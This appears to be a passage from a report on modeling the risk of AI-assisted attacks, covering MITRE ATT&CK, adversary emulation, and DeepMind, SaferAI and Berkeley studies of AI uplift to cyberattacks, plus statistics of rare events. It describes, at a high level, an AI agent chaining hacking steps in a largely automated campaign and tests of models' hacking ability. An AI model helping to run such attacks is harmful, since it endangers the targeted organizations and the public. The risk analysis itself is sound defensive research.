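MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains a far more detailed catalog of attackers' behavior, called ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020), a paper on the catalog's design, explains that models such as the kill chain and STRIDE help people understand attackers' broad goals but do not show the individual actions attackers take. Lists of software flaws are more specific, but they do not show why an attacker would use a particular flaw. ATT&CK is meant to provide a level of detail between the two.

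The columns of the MITRE ATT&CK matrix are tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals. Under each tactic are techniques for achieving it. For example, copying stored passwords from a computer is a technique under the tactic "credential access". Many techniques have more specific versions called sub-techniques. Separate pages list which known groups have used each technique, with references.

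The first public version of ATT&CK, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The main matrix, for ordinary office and cloud networks, now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for the October release. It had 14 tactics until this year, when MITRE split the largest, "defense evasion", in two, as announced in the April *Updates* (2026). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that "stealth" now covers avoiding detection and "defense impairment" covers disabling or breaking defenses.

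People often describe ATT&CK as a list of things that attackers have been seen to do. The actual rule is looser. Strom and colleagues accept four grades of evidence:

- Public sources report that attackers use the technique.
- Private sources report its use, and public sources show that the technique exists.
- Attackers are probably using it, but for some reason nobody reports it.
- Nobody has reported its use at all, but security researchers have published the technique and attackers seem likely to adopt it.

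MITRE's staff use their discretion in the last two cases, so they can add a technique before its first known use. They try to leave out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to bother with because they are difficult or not very useful. This filter makes sense for everyday defense, but it may exclude difficult techniques that hardly anyone would try and that an analyst of catastrophic risk needs to consider.

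Strom and colleagues also limit what counts as an ATT&CK model. They exclude catalogs built in the same style for fields with little or no information about attackers, perhaps because none operate there, since much of the content would have to come from theory and testers' inventions. They also exclude catalogs about something other than computer networks, such as disinformation. They consider both kinds of catalog legitimate and potentially useful. A catalog of AI-assisted biological attacks would fall outside ATT&CK on both grounds, because there are few known attackers and most of the steps take place away from a computer.

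### How adversary emulation works

MITRE's researchers built ATT&CK for their own exercises, in which one team imitated known attackers on part of MITRE's network and another tried to detect them. They measured success mainly by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" The purpose of adversary emulation is still to answer that question.

In adversary emulation, testers first choose a group that might attack the organization, such as APT29 (Cozy Bear). They collect what is known about its methods, starting with MITRE's profile of the group and adding recent reports. They then write a plan that puts the techniques in a realistic order. According to Praetorian, a company that runs such tests, the plan specifies the tools and commands for every action, the traces each action should leave in the defenders' records, and what will count as success. The testers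 carry out the plan on the real network or a copy of it, then compare what the defenders noticed with what they should have noticed.

MITRE has run yearly public adversary emulation tests of security products since 2018. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, a 2024 analysis of these tests, describes how MITRE scores them. If an emulated attack has 20 steps, and a product records raw data about 16 of them and adds context for 10 of those, such as what the attacker was trying to do, its "telemetry coverage" is 16 and its "analytic coverage" is 10. The difference matters because recorded data will not stop an attack if nobody recognizes it as suspicious.

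Even a perfect score would apply only to the steps in the plan. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, giving the example of a command that displays a computer's network settings. Technicians use it routinely, and attackers use it to learn about the network. A defender who records every use of that command may still miss an attacker who gets the same information with a different one. Organizations nonetheless measure their security by the share of ATT&CK techniques they can detect. Virkud, Inam and colleagues say in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that it is unclear whether this share is a suitable measure. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since introduced measures of the depth and quality of detection, as its *Blog Posts* explain.

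Red teaming differs from adversary emulation, although the same people often do both. Strom and colleagues define a red team as one that thinks like an attacker but does not work from intelligence about a known one. It tries to reach a goal without being noticed, by whatever route it can find. An emulation team should keep to its plan even if it finds an easier route than APT29's, whereas a red team should take the easier route.

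Testers have no group to emulate for a catastrophe that nobody has caused. They can imitate known hackers for the parts of an attack that resemble ordinary hacking, but for the rest they need red teaming or something like it. They then lose the main advantage of emulation, which is that it copies what a documented attacker did.

### The argument that these methods look backward

Suneel Sundar, of the same MITRE center, writes in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (2026) that defenders should read their adversaries' playbooks and base their defense on them. One objection is that defenders can only use playbooks that already exist and have been found. Most entries in the catalog come from detected attacks, which are a biased sample of all attacks. A new kind of attack has no entry, so a defender who works from the catalog will not prepare for it.

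The bias can be large. Suppose 100 careless groups and 100 careful ones are active, and defenders detect 80% of the careless groups and 5% of the careful ones. They will know of 85 groups, of which 80 (94%) are careless, although only half of all active groups are. Publication distorts the sample further, because the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge. They also do not accept leaked or classified material as evidence about groups, and they have less information about attacks on Mac and Linux computers than on Windows.

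ATT&CK's history supports the last step of the argument. Until 2019, its tactics mostly described how spies get into a network and take information out, and none covered damage. MITRE added the "impact" tactic only after a rise in ransomware, disk-wiping attacks and other sabotage. In 2018, a company could in principle have detected every technique in the matrix without testing itself against an intruder who wanted to destroy its data.

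The delay in recording a particular attack is now shorter but still considerable. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that one person working with AI broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to ATT&CK in October. An eight-month delay is tolerable for a method that criminals will use for years, but an entry added after the attack is no help if the attack happens only once.

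A study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows a subtler gap: ATT&CK had entries for the steps of an attack but not for the way an AI agent linked them together. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. The attacker rated most dangerous had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. This attacker differed from the others in using an AI agent that linked the steps and made decisions with little human direction.

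The same campaign targeted about 30 organizations in September 2025, and MITRE has since broken it into its component techniques. The October 2026 release also added techniques that involve AI. These additions may close part of the gap, but MITRE could make them only because Anthropic had noticed the campaign and published an account of it.

### Old steps in new attacks

The best reply to the argument is that new attacks consist largely of old steps. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fit existing ATT&CK categories. Even the AI-run campaign used freely available tools, including network scanners and password crackers. A defender who can catch intruders at any of the familiar steps may not need to have seen the whole attack before, as Lockheed Martin's third email showed.

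The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, so activity that was hard to classify was less likely to be in the sample. The categories are also broad, and MITRE's staff may widen an existing technique to include a new behavior, so a lot of new behavior can fit ATT&CK even if nobody predicted it.

Attackers may also come to reuse their tools less. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts had used AI to develop their own tools, mostly malicious software. Hutchins and colleagues expected attackers to repeat themselves because new tools are expensive. If AI makes them cheap, defenders who look for traces of previously used programs will catch fewer attackers. Defenders who look for behavior, such as an unusual pattern of logins, should be less affected.

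Another reply is that many defenses, such as prompt software updates, careful control of passwords and barriers between parts of a network, work whatever the attacker wants. A hospital that stops intruders from moving between its computers hinders them whether they came for money or to harm patients. For cyberattacks, this answers much of the historical objection, because a defender can prepare for an unprecedented disaster by blocking well-known steps.

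ATT&CK does not show which attacks would be catastrophic, because it classifies actions by kind and not by scale. Wiping disks is the same technique whether the attacker does it to one laptop or to the computers in every hospital in a country. The "impact" techniques cover damage to information and computer systems, but not any deaths that follow. Analysts have to estimate that harm separately, as do the researchers who have built quantitative risk models on ATT&CK.

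An attack can still be divided into stages when most of it happens outside computer networks, though familiar computer defenses matter less. Hutchins and colleagues cite earlier work that followed roadside bombings from the funding of the bombers to the explosion, and a US Army model that divides terrorist planning into seven steps. Analysts of catastrophic AI misuse can likewise ask experts which stages an attacker would have to complete, and look for one that every route includes. But roadside bombings were frequent enough for investigators to compare one with the next. Without such cases, experts can propose stages, but they have no indicators from earlier attacks to help them recognize when an attacker has reached one.

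## What happens when attack-chain methods are used to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Analysts have more data about cyberattacks than about any other dangerous misuse of AI, so attack-chain methods have the best chance of producing a usable estimate here. Three groups have published detailed attempts. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the stages of an attack at which AI would save attackers the most effort. SaferAI, an organization that works on managing AI risk, estimated the yearly cost of nine kinds of attack. A group at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a way to combine many kinds of evidence into a running estimate. All three groups drew on the kill chain or ATT&CK and concentrated on attacks that already happen often.

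### Looking for the expensive stages

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had collected from more than 20 countries. The DeepMind team used these and other records of break-ins to choose seven representative types of attack: phishing (deceptive messages), malicious software, overloading a service, intercepting communications, two ways of inserting hostile code into websites, and exploiting flaws unknown to the software's maker.

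They argue that AI is dangerous in this field mainly because it makes difficult stages of an attack cheap. They suggest that a developer could track the cost of a fixed "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves, much as a statistics office measures inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year.

Ten security specialists at Google assessed which stages take the most work in thirteen well-known attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. Each specialist took two cases and estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need for each stage to repeat the attack without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

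If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost 36% less, and an attacker could mount about 56% more attacks on the same budget. These figures apply to attackers who could already do the work. The same help would also make attacks possible for someone who could not have managed weaponization at any price, and a percentage saving does not measure that effect.

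A single case also had a large effect on the averages. The last stage, in which intruders carry out their objective, cost an average of $525,000 across the thirteen attacks, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose the thirteen cases for their severity, so the analysis included rare attacks, but only ones that had happened. They selected the seven attack types by severity, the likely benefit from AI, and "prevalence", meaning how often an attack type occurs in practice. An attack that nobody has carried out has a prevalence of zero, so the more weight analysts give to prevalence, the less likely they are to select such an attack for estimation. Prevalence is still a sensible criterion for a company deciding what to defend against this year.

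The team then gave 50 hacking challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That result is now out of date, since attackers ran the largely automated campaign against about 30 organizations later the same year. A more lasting finding is that most existing tests of AI hacking concentrated on exploiting software flaws, even though the model solved only 6% of those challenges and 40% of the ones about avoiding detection. The team found this gap by laying the tests out along the attack chain.

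Rodriguez and colleagues' method ranks the stages of an attack by cost to show testers and defenders where to look. They did not set out to estimate risk. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many attackers there are and how much damage they do.

### A formula for yearly harm

SaferAI's researchers tried to supply both. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the harm from each kind of attack as

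expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Their most detailed example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a known flaw that the company has not fixed, copies its data, encrypts the originals, and asks for around $100,000. For the baseline, without significant help from AI, they made these estimates:

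| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

They put the chance of success at about 10%. The most likely values therefore give 10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year. If each did $500,000 of damage (an invented figure), the expected harm would be $100 million a year.

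The chance of success is itself a product. The team went through ATT&CK's tactics and kept those whose failure would stop the whole attack. They then multiplied the chances of succeeding at each one, given success so far:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

In the ransomware example, the baseline chances of success include 70% for gaining higher privileges on a computer, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the final encryption. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80, or about 36%, and the other steps bring the overall chance down to roughly 10%. Because the chances are multiplied, small improvements compound. If AI raised each of these three chances by a tenth of its value, the attacker's overall chance would rise by about a third.

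To keep the questions manageable, the team asked experts to estimate the chance of success at each step given only that the attacker had passed the one before it. This works only if the expert pictures an attacker who has passed all the earlier steps too, because success at any of them may affect the chance of passing the next, as with the burglar's two locks.

Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees but decided that they "capture the wrong level of abstraction" for their purpose. An analyst draws an attack tree for a particular network, and no single network can represent thousands of different companies. Data are also scarce at that level of detail, and experts would have had to estimate an unmanageable number of probabilities. The team chose ATT&CK over the kill chain because ATT&CK's longer list of tactics could describe both simple and elaborate attacks.

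This choice limits each scenario to one main route. An attacker can use alternative techniques within a step, but the model leaves out entirely different paths to the same goal. It may therefore make the target look safer than it is, as the safe's tree would if it left out bribery.

### What holds the baseline in place

Ransomware is a common crime that many companies and police forces track, but the starting figures are still uncertain. The team arrived at ten gangs by first assuming that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by others. They then assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 40% of those target companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through software flaws, which leaves nine or ten. Several of these fractions are guesses or come from surveys that measured something slightly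 different.

The number of attempts was even harder to estimate. One published figure is 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for every criminal involved, so it is presumably a count of something much smaller than an attempted break-in. The team therefore estimated the number in three other ways. They got 150 attempts a year from the working hours of a ten-person gang, and 400 from the income such a gang would need. The third estimate came from crime records, which suggest three or four successful attacks per criminal per year. At a 10% success rate, a gang of ten would have to make about 350 attempts a year to match that. The team settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

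Working backward from the record of actual crimes keeps the estimated number of successful attacks the same even when the analyst guesses one factor badly. If the true success rate were 5% instead of 10%, the same reasoning would give 700 attempts instead of 350, and the number of successful attacks would still be 35 per gang. An attack that nobody has ever completed has no such record, so an error in any factor directly changes the estimate.

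The team combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its estimated range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. This is better than multiplying the extremes, which would give a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year in the ransomware example, because both factors are unlikely to be extreme at once. If they were unrelated, both would fall in their lowest 5% in only one draw out of 400. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high guesses stay together.

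### From test scores to uplift

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to one of two standard tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards). They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test and asked experts how a factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. This let experts estimate the effect of systems that did not exist yet.

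The questions are hard to answer because nobody has data linking success at a puzzle to the number of ransomware gangs in the world. The link rests entirely on judgment, and it is weakest for steps that the tests do not cover at all, such as deceiving people.

For the ransomware scenario, the team ran a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The study had about 50 questions and took weeks or months.

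The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit. One expert gave a figure one-third the size of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. With nine participants, one careless answer can noticeably change the result. Experts whose answers were further from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, as the correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.80.

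Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both the human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the other eight estimates are too low if the same pattern holds for them.

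The human estimates were also much more skewed. Their average lay above the range that contained the middle half of the results, so at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below average and a minority of very bad ones pulled the average up. The simulated experts' estimates mostly lacked this skew. For estimating catastrophic risk, that is a more serious defect than a low average, because catastrophes lie in the long upper end of the range.

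### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

Estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025. The estimates rose further with a hypothetical system able to solve every task in both tests. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others it came mainly from AI improving attackers' chances of success or raising the damage.

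The count of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to provide a non-negligible advantage. A majority was therefore likely to show uplift. The largest increase for 2025 systems was in a scenario where an amateur tricks a company into paying a false invoice. The increase is plausible, since AI writes convincing emails, but the scenario depends on deceiving people, which neither test measures.

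The two decreases, in espionage by a top-level state agency and in ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. The explanation from the simulated experts was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But the team noticed another cause, the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

The formula that the team used for the average of a quantity shows how this can happen. With lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, it is

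average = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the ends of the baseline range for the number of gangs are treated as limits, a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40 give an average of 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and answers 8, 10 and 12. The most likely number is unchanged, but the average is now 10. AI appears to have reduced the number of gangs by about a quarter because the expert's answer cuts off the upper end of the range.

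The scenario about sabotage at a large infrastructure site bears more directly on catastrophe. According to the simulated experts, the AI of the time could not give meaningful help with the sophisticated exploits such an attack requires, but a system able to solve every test task probably could. If one difficult step holds back a whole class of attacks, the estimated risk may hardly change over several generations of AI and then rise quickly, and extrapolating from the earlier estimates would miss that rise.

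Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but suggest that the comparisons may still help set priorities, though even these need care because of the problem with the ranges. Their better argument is that publishing numbers lets other people find exactly where they disagree. Their long appendix allows this, and most of the criticisms above would have been impossible if they had simply rated the risk "high".

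### Where the formula stops working

The team narrowed a vast number of possible attacks to nine by favoring those with a historical record and removing those they considered unrealistic. They ruled out a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, for example, because hobbyists generally can't. Yet an AI system that enabled hobbyists to do so would be among the most worrying developments in this field.

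The team returns to the problem in its list of limitations, using the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If this never happens today, the baseline number of attackers is zero. An analyst who believes that AI doubles the number of ransomware gangs can raise an estimate from 10 to 20, but doubling zero still gives zero. The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is also undefined. The analyst therefore has to propose absolute numbers of attackers and attempts without a nonzero baseline to scale up, which the team calls a different kind of challenge.

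The analyst in that example at least knows which attack to ask about. Murray and colleagues say their approach does not work for an entirely new kind of attack that only AI makes possible, and that a different one would be needed.

Even for familiar attacks, the estimates have another limitation, because the experts estimated average damage per attack and their uncertainty about it, and nobody modeled extreme outcomes separately. Suppose that 999 attacks out of 1,000 cause $100,000 of damage each and the last one causes $1 billion. The average is $1.1 million per attack, and about 91% of it comes from the single disaster. An expert who thinks of a typical attack and gives a range of $50,000 to $500,000 would be right about 999 of the attacks but miss most of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably behaves somewhat like this and that modeling extreme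 outcomes separately would help.

They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, as on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. An expected yearly loss does not give that chance. It also does not count deaths, because the team measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, while accepting that attacks on infrastructure can kill.

Two other simplifications tend to make the risk look higher. The team assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, which ignores any safeguards that work. They also left out improvements in defense, reasoning that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. The missing tail, the missing routes and the cautious simulated experts tend to make the risk look lower, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

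### Berkeley's networks and the phishing case

The Berkeley group set out to answer a different question, how to tell when AI-enabled cyber risk has become intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones built to calculate a single total. The Berkeley group wants networks that analysts can query in several directions and update when new evidence arrives.

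Their case study is phishing. They collected findings on how AI affects the quality of deceptive messages, the choice of victims, automation and the volume of attacks, and on how well defenders detect such messages. They then proposed turning these findings into nodes, such as message credibility and how quickly defenders adapt. In one experiment they included, people clicked on 54% of messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing messages.

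A toy network with two nodes shows how this would work. Suppose that 20% of phishing messages are of expert quality, and that people click on 54% of those and 12% of ordinary ones, as above. The chance of a click on a random message is (0.2 × 0.54) + (0.8 × 0.12), or about 20%. If AI raises the share of expert-quality messages to 70%, the chance rises to about 41%. The analyst can also reason backward from a click. Under the original shares, the chance that a clicked message was of expert quality is 0.108 / 0.204, or about 53%. In a larger network, an analyst can enter a new test result or incident at one node and use the same rule to update the probabilities at the others.

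Phishing is a good test case for attack-chain methods because data are plentiful. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. But the average reported loss is small. In 2024 the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation, with just over $70 million in reported losses, or roughly $360 per complaint. At that rate, it would take nearly three million complaints to reach $1 billion. A bank could learn a lot about next year's fraud from a well-calibrated model of phishing, but almost nothing about a single catastrophic attack, even though such an attack might begin with a phishing message.

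Jackson and colleagues start with common attacks because they think AI developers neglect the ordinary methods that AI may gradually improve. They criticize developers for instead defining their risk thresholds around new and unlikely attacks, such as an AI system breaking into a fully protected company network on its own. This criticism is fair if the aim is to reduce total losses from cybercrime. If the aim is to prevent the worst outcomes, developers are right to focus on unlikely attacks, and a better criticism is that they describe those attacks too vaguely.

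The group nevertheless argues that Bayesian networks suit rare, severe events. Unlike most statistical methods, they don't require a history of disasters, because the analyst can instead estimate how likely the conditions that would lead to one are. Researchers have used them for ship collisions and for chemical plant accidents in which a failure in one unit spreads to the next. Even when the resulting probability is unreliable, building the network requires the analyst to state what would have to be true for the event to happen.

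The last point is the most convincing, and it would hold even if the network contained no numbers. The comparison with ships and chemical plants is weaker. Ship collisions are rare, but ships sail known routes every day, and investigators can study the collisions that happen. An analyst modeling an unprecedented AI-assisted attack can draw an equally clear diagram, but may have to guess the probability at every node that matters.

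The Berkeley group acknowledges most of these difficulties. Data on AI-enabled incidents are often unavailable, and experts disagree about how serious the theoretical threats are. Security companies supply much of the evidence, and they may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. The network goes out of date unless someone keeps revising both its structure and its numbers. The results are also hard to validate because no data set shows when a risk has become intolerable, so the group suggests indirect checks, such as whether the results agree with those of red teams. Finally, no calculation can settle how much risk a society should accept.

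The group also says that cybersecurity suits the method especially well because the field has a strong evidence base. That is probably right, so success with phishing would not show that the method works where there is little evidence.

### Are STRIDE and ATT&CK the wrong tools?

Later in 2026, Jackson and colleagues, a group that included some of the Berkeley and SaferAI researchers, wrote the workshop paper that found no agreement on the state of the art in AI risk modeling. They also write that STRIDE, ATT&CK and similar security frameworks were designed for "human-driven threats with relatively stable characteristics". In their view, these frameworks do not account for AI systems that act as attackers, cannot keep up with rapid changes in AI abilities, and lack the causal structure to trace how a particular ability makes a particular attack possible.

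MITRE's October additions to ATT&CK made the objection about AI attackers partly out of date, and most of the catalog applies whether a person or a program performs the action. The objection about speed is stronger, because an analyst deciding whether to release a new AI model needs to know what attackers will do with it.

The lack of causal structure is the most important of the three, and SaferAI's work illustrates it. ATT&CK gave the team a list of steps and a common vocabulary. The team had to use criminal records, test scores and expert judgment to determine which steps an attack needs, how likely each is to succeed, how success at one affects the next, and how a better AI system changes any of this. The quality of the estimate depended on these additions.

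The same workshop paper points out a related weakness in older engineering methods. Classical probabilistic risk assessment, developed for nuclear plants, assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system may fail, so replacing ATT&CK with fault trees would not solve the problem of unlisted attacks. Bayesian networks represent the links between steps better than simpler models do, but the paper warns that large ones are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

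### An attack type left out of scope

Each of these projects had to leave something out, and a reasonable omission can become a serious one within two years. Guo, Potter and colleagues' survey *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, which first appeared in April 2025, used the kill chain and ATT&CK to sort attacks into seven steps. For each step, it recorded whether AI had shown no effect, had worked in research, had appeared in real attacks, or was in large-scale use.

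They left out attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, because these were "currently beyond AI's capabilities". On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models.

Guo and colleagues were describing AI as it was, and they added that it might become useful for such attacks later, so they did not make a false prediction. The companies announced a discovery, which does not show that anyone can carry out an attack. They withheld their methods and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

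Someone who reused the survey's list of attack steps in late 2026 might not notice that breaking encryption was missing, because the explanation is in the methods section, not in the list. The same can happen with a borrowed attack tree. Updating such a threat model therefore means rechecking what its makers excluded, and why, as well as revising the entries they kept.

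## What does a low base rate do to the estimates?

SaferAI's researchers could check their ransomware estimate against a record of actual crimes. When a catastrophe has never happened, the record contains only years without one. Analysts then have to base their estimates on guesses about the separate steps involved, on smaller, similar events, or on an argument that the catastrophe is nearly impossible.

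### What quiet years show

If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three. Fifty years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 6% a year.

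That 6% is an upper limit rather than a best guess. The true risk may be far lower, but the record can't establish that. An analyst would need 3,000 years without an event to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000 a year. A record without events also gives little help in choosing between small probabilities. Fifty years without an event have a 95% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 99.5% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. Observing them gives almost no reason to prefer one figure over the other, although the expected harm differs by a factor of ten.

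The rule also assumes that conditions have not changed. If a new tool makes attempts ten times as frequent, fifty years without the tool provide only as much evidence as five years with it, and the upper limit rises to about 45%. This figure comes from the full equation because the 3/*n* shortcut is accurate only for large *n*. If an AI system gained some ability a year ago, the relevant record is one year long, and the limit is 95%.

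### Ten steps in a row

Analysts who have no record of past cases usually break the event into steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and an analyst gives each a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A colleague gives each step 70%, which the two would probably consider a minor disagreement on any single step. The colleague's estimate for all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, which is about 29 times as high.

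This makes uplift hard to measure. If an AI system raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, the risk would be 29 times as high. But an analyst whose estimates are accurate only to within 20 percentage points could not distinguish that increase from an estimation error.

Both calculations also treat the steps as unrelated. Suppose instead that half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is still 50%. But the chance that a randomly chosen group completes all ten is

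0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 17%,

which is nearly 180 times the simple product. A group that passes the first step is probably skilled, so its chance at the second is 82%, and by the fourth it is close to 90%. An analyst who keeps using 50% has failed to learn from the group's success so far.

In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Assuming independence saves modelers work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and each pair might need its own estimate of dependence. The example above avoids most of that work by representing the shared cause, skill, once.

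### The dispute over the "multiple-stage fallacy"

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, revisited the forecast after Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

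Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and describes three errors behind it. People fail to condition each stage on success in all the earlier ones. They forget that some stages have alternatives. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. For example, if ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all succeed is 60%, but a cautious expert who says 80% for each would get 11%.

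One of his examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people to revive them later, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and left out alternative routes because he thought them very unlikely. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine having been surprised several times in a row. But he argued that two examples do not show that the method usually fails, and that businesses successfully use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase.

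The business example supports the method where the base rate is high. A shop can count how many of last month's visitors reached each step rather than guess, but nobody has such counts for an unprecedented attack.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid if each is conditional on the earlier ones, so "fallacy" is too strong a word for the method itself. The dispute is about whether people can estimate those conditional probabilities correctly. For AI misuse, the most likely mistake is to underestimate how closely the steps are related, because the same attacker and the same AI system are involved in every step. Both this mistake and leaving out alternative routes make the final estimate too low.

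The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding routes can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. An analyst who finds 1% too precise and writes 7% for each route will get about 52%.

### Why past averages mislead

Average losses often depend heavily on rare, extreme years, which makes them hard to estimate from short records, however carefully kept. Suppose a hazard costs $1 million in most years but $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The true average is about $11 million a year. Someone with 20 years of records has an 82% chance of having seen no bad year, and would estimate the average at $1 million. Someone whose 20 years included one bad year would estimate it at about $51 million.

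Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail. Damage from cyberattacks probably has one too, as SaferAI's team acknowledged.

Terrorism has a longer public record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were, given the other 13,273 deadly attacks in a worldwide database covering 1968 to 2007. They counted an attack as catastrophic if it killed at least 2,749 people, the database's figure for New York. They removed that attack from the data, so the largest remaining event had about 500 deaths, and fitted several mathematical curves to the attacks that killed ten or more people. They repeated the fitting on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varied.

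One of these curves was a power law, in which the probability of an event with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α). They estimated α at about 2.4. On that curve, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times as rare as attacks that kill at least 100, which is a slow decline. The chance that any one attack would be catastrophic was only about 0.000027, but over 13,274 attacks this adds up:

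1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30%.

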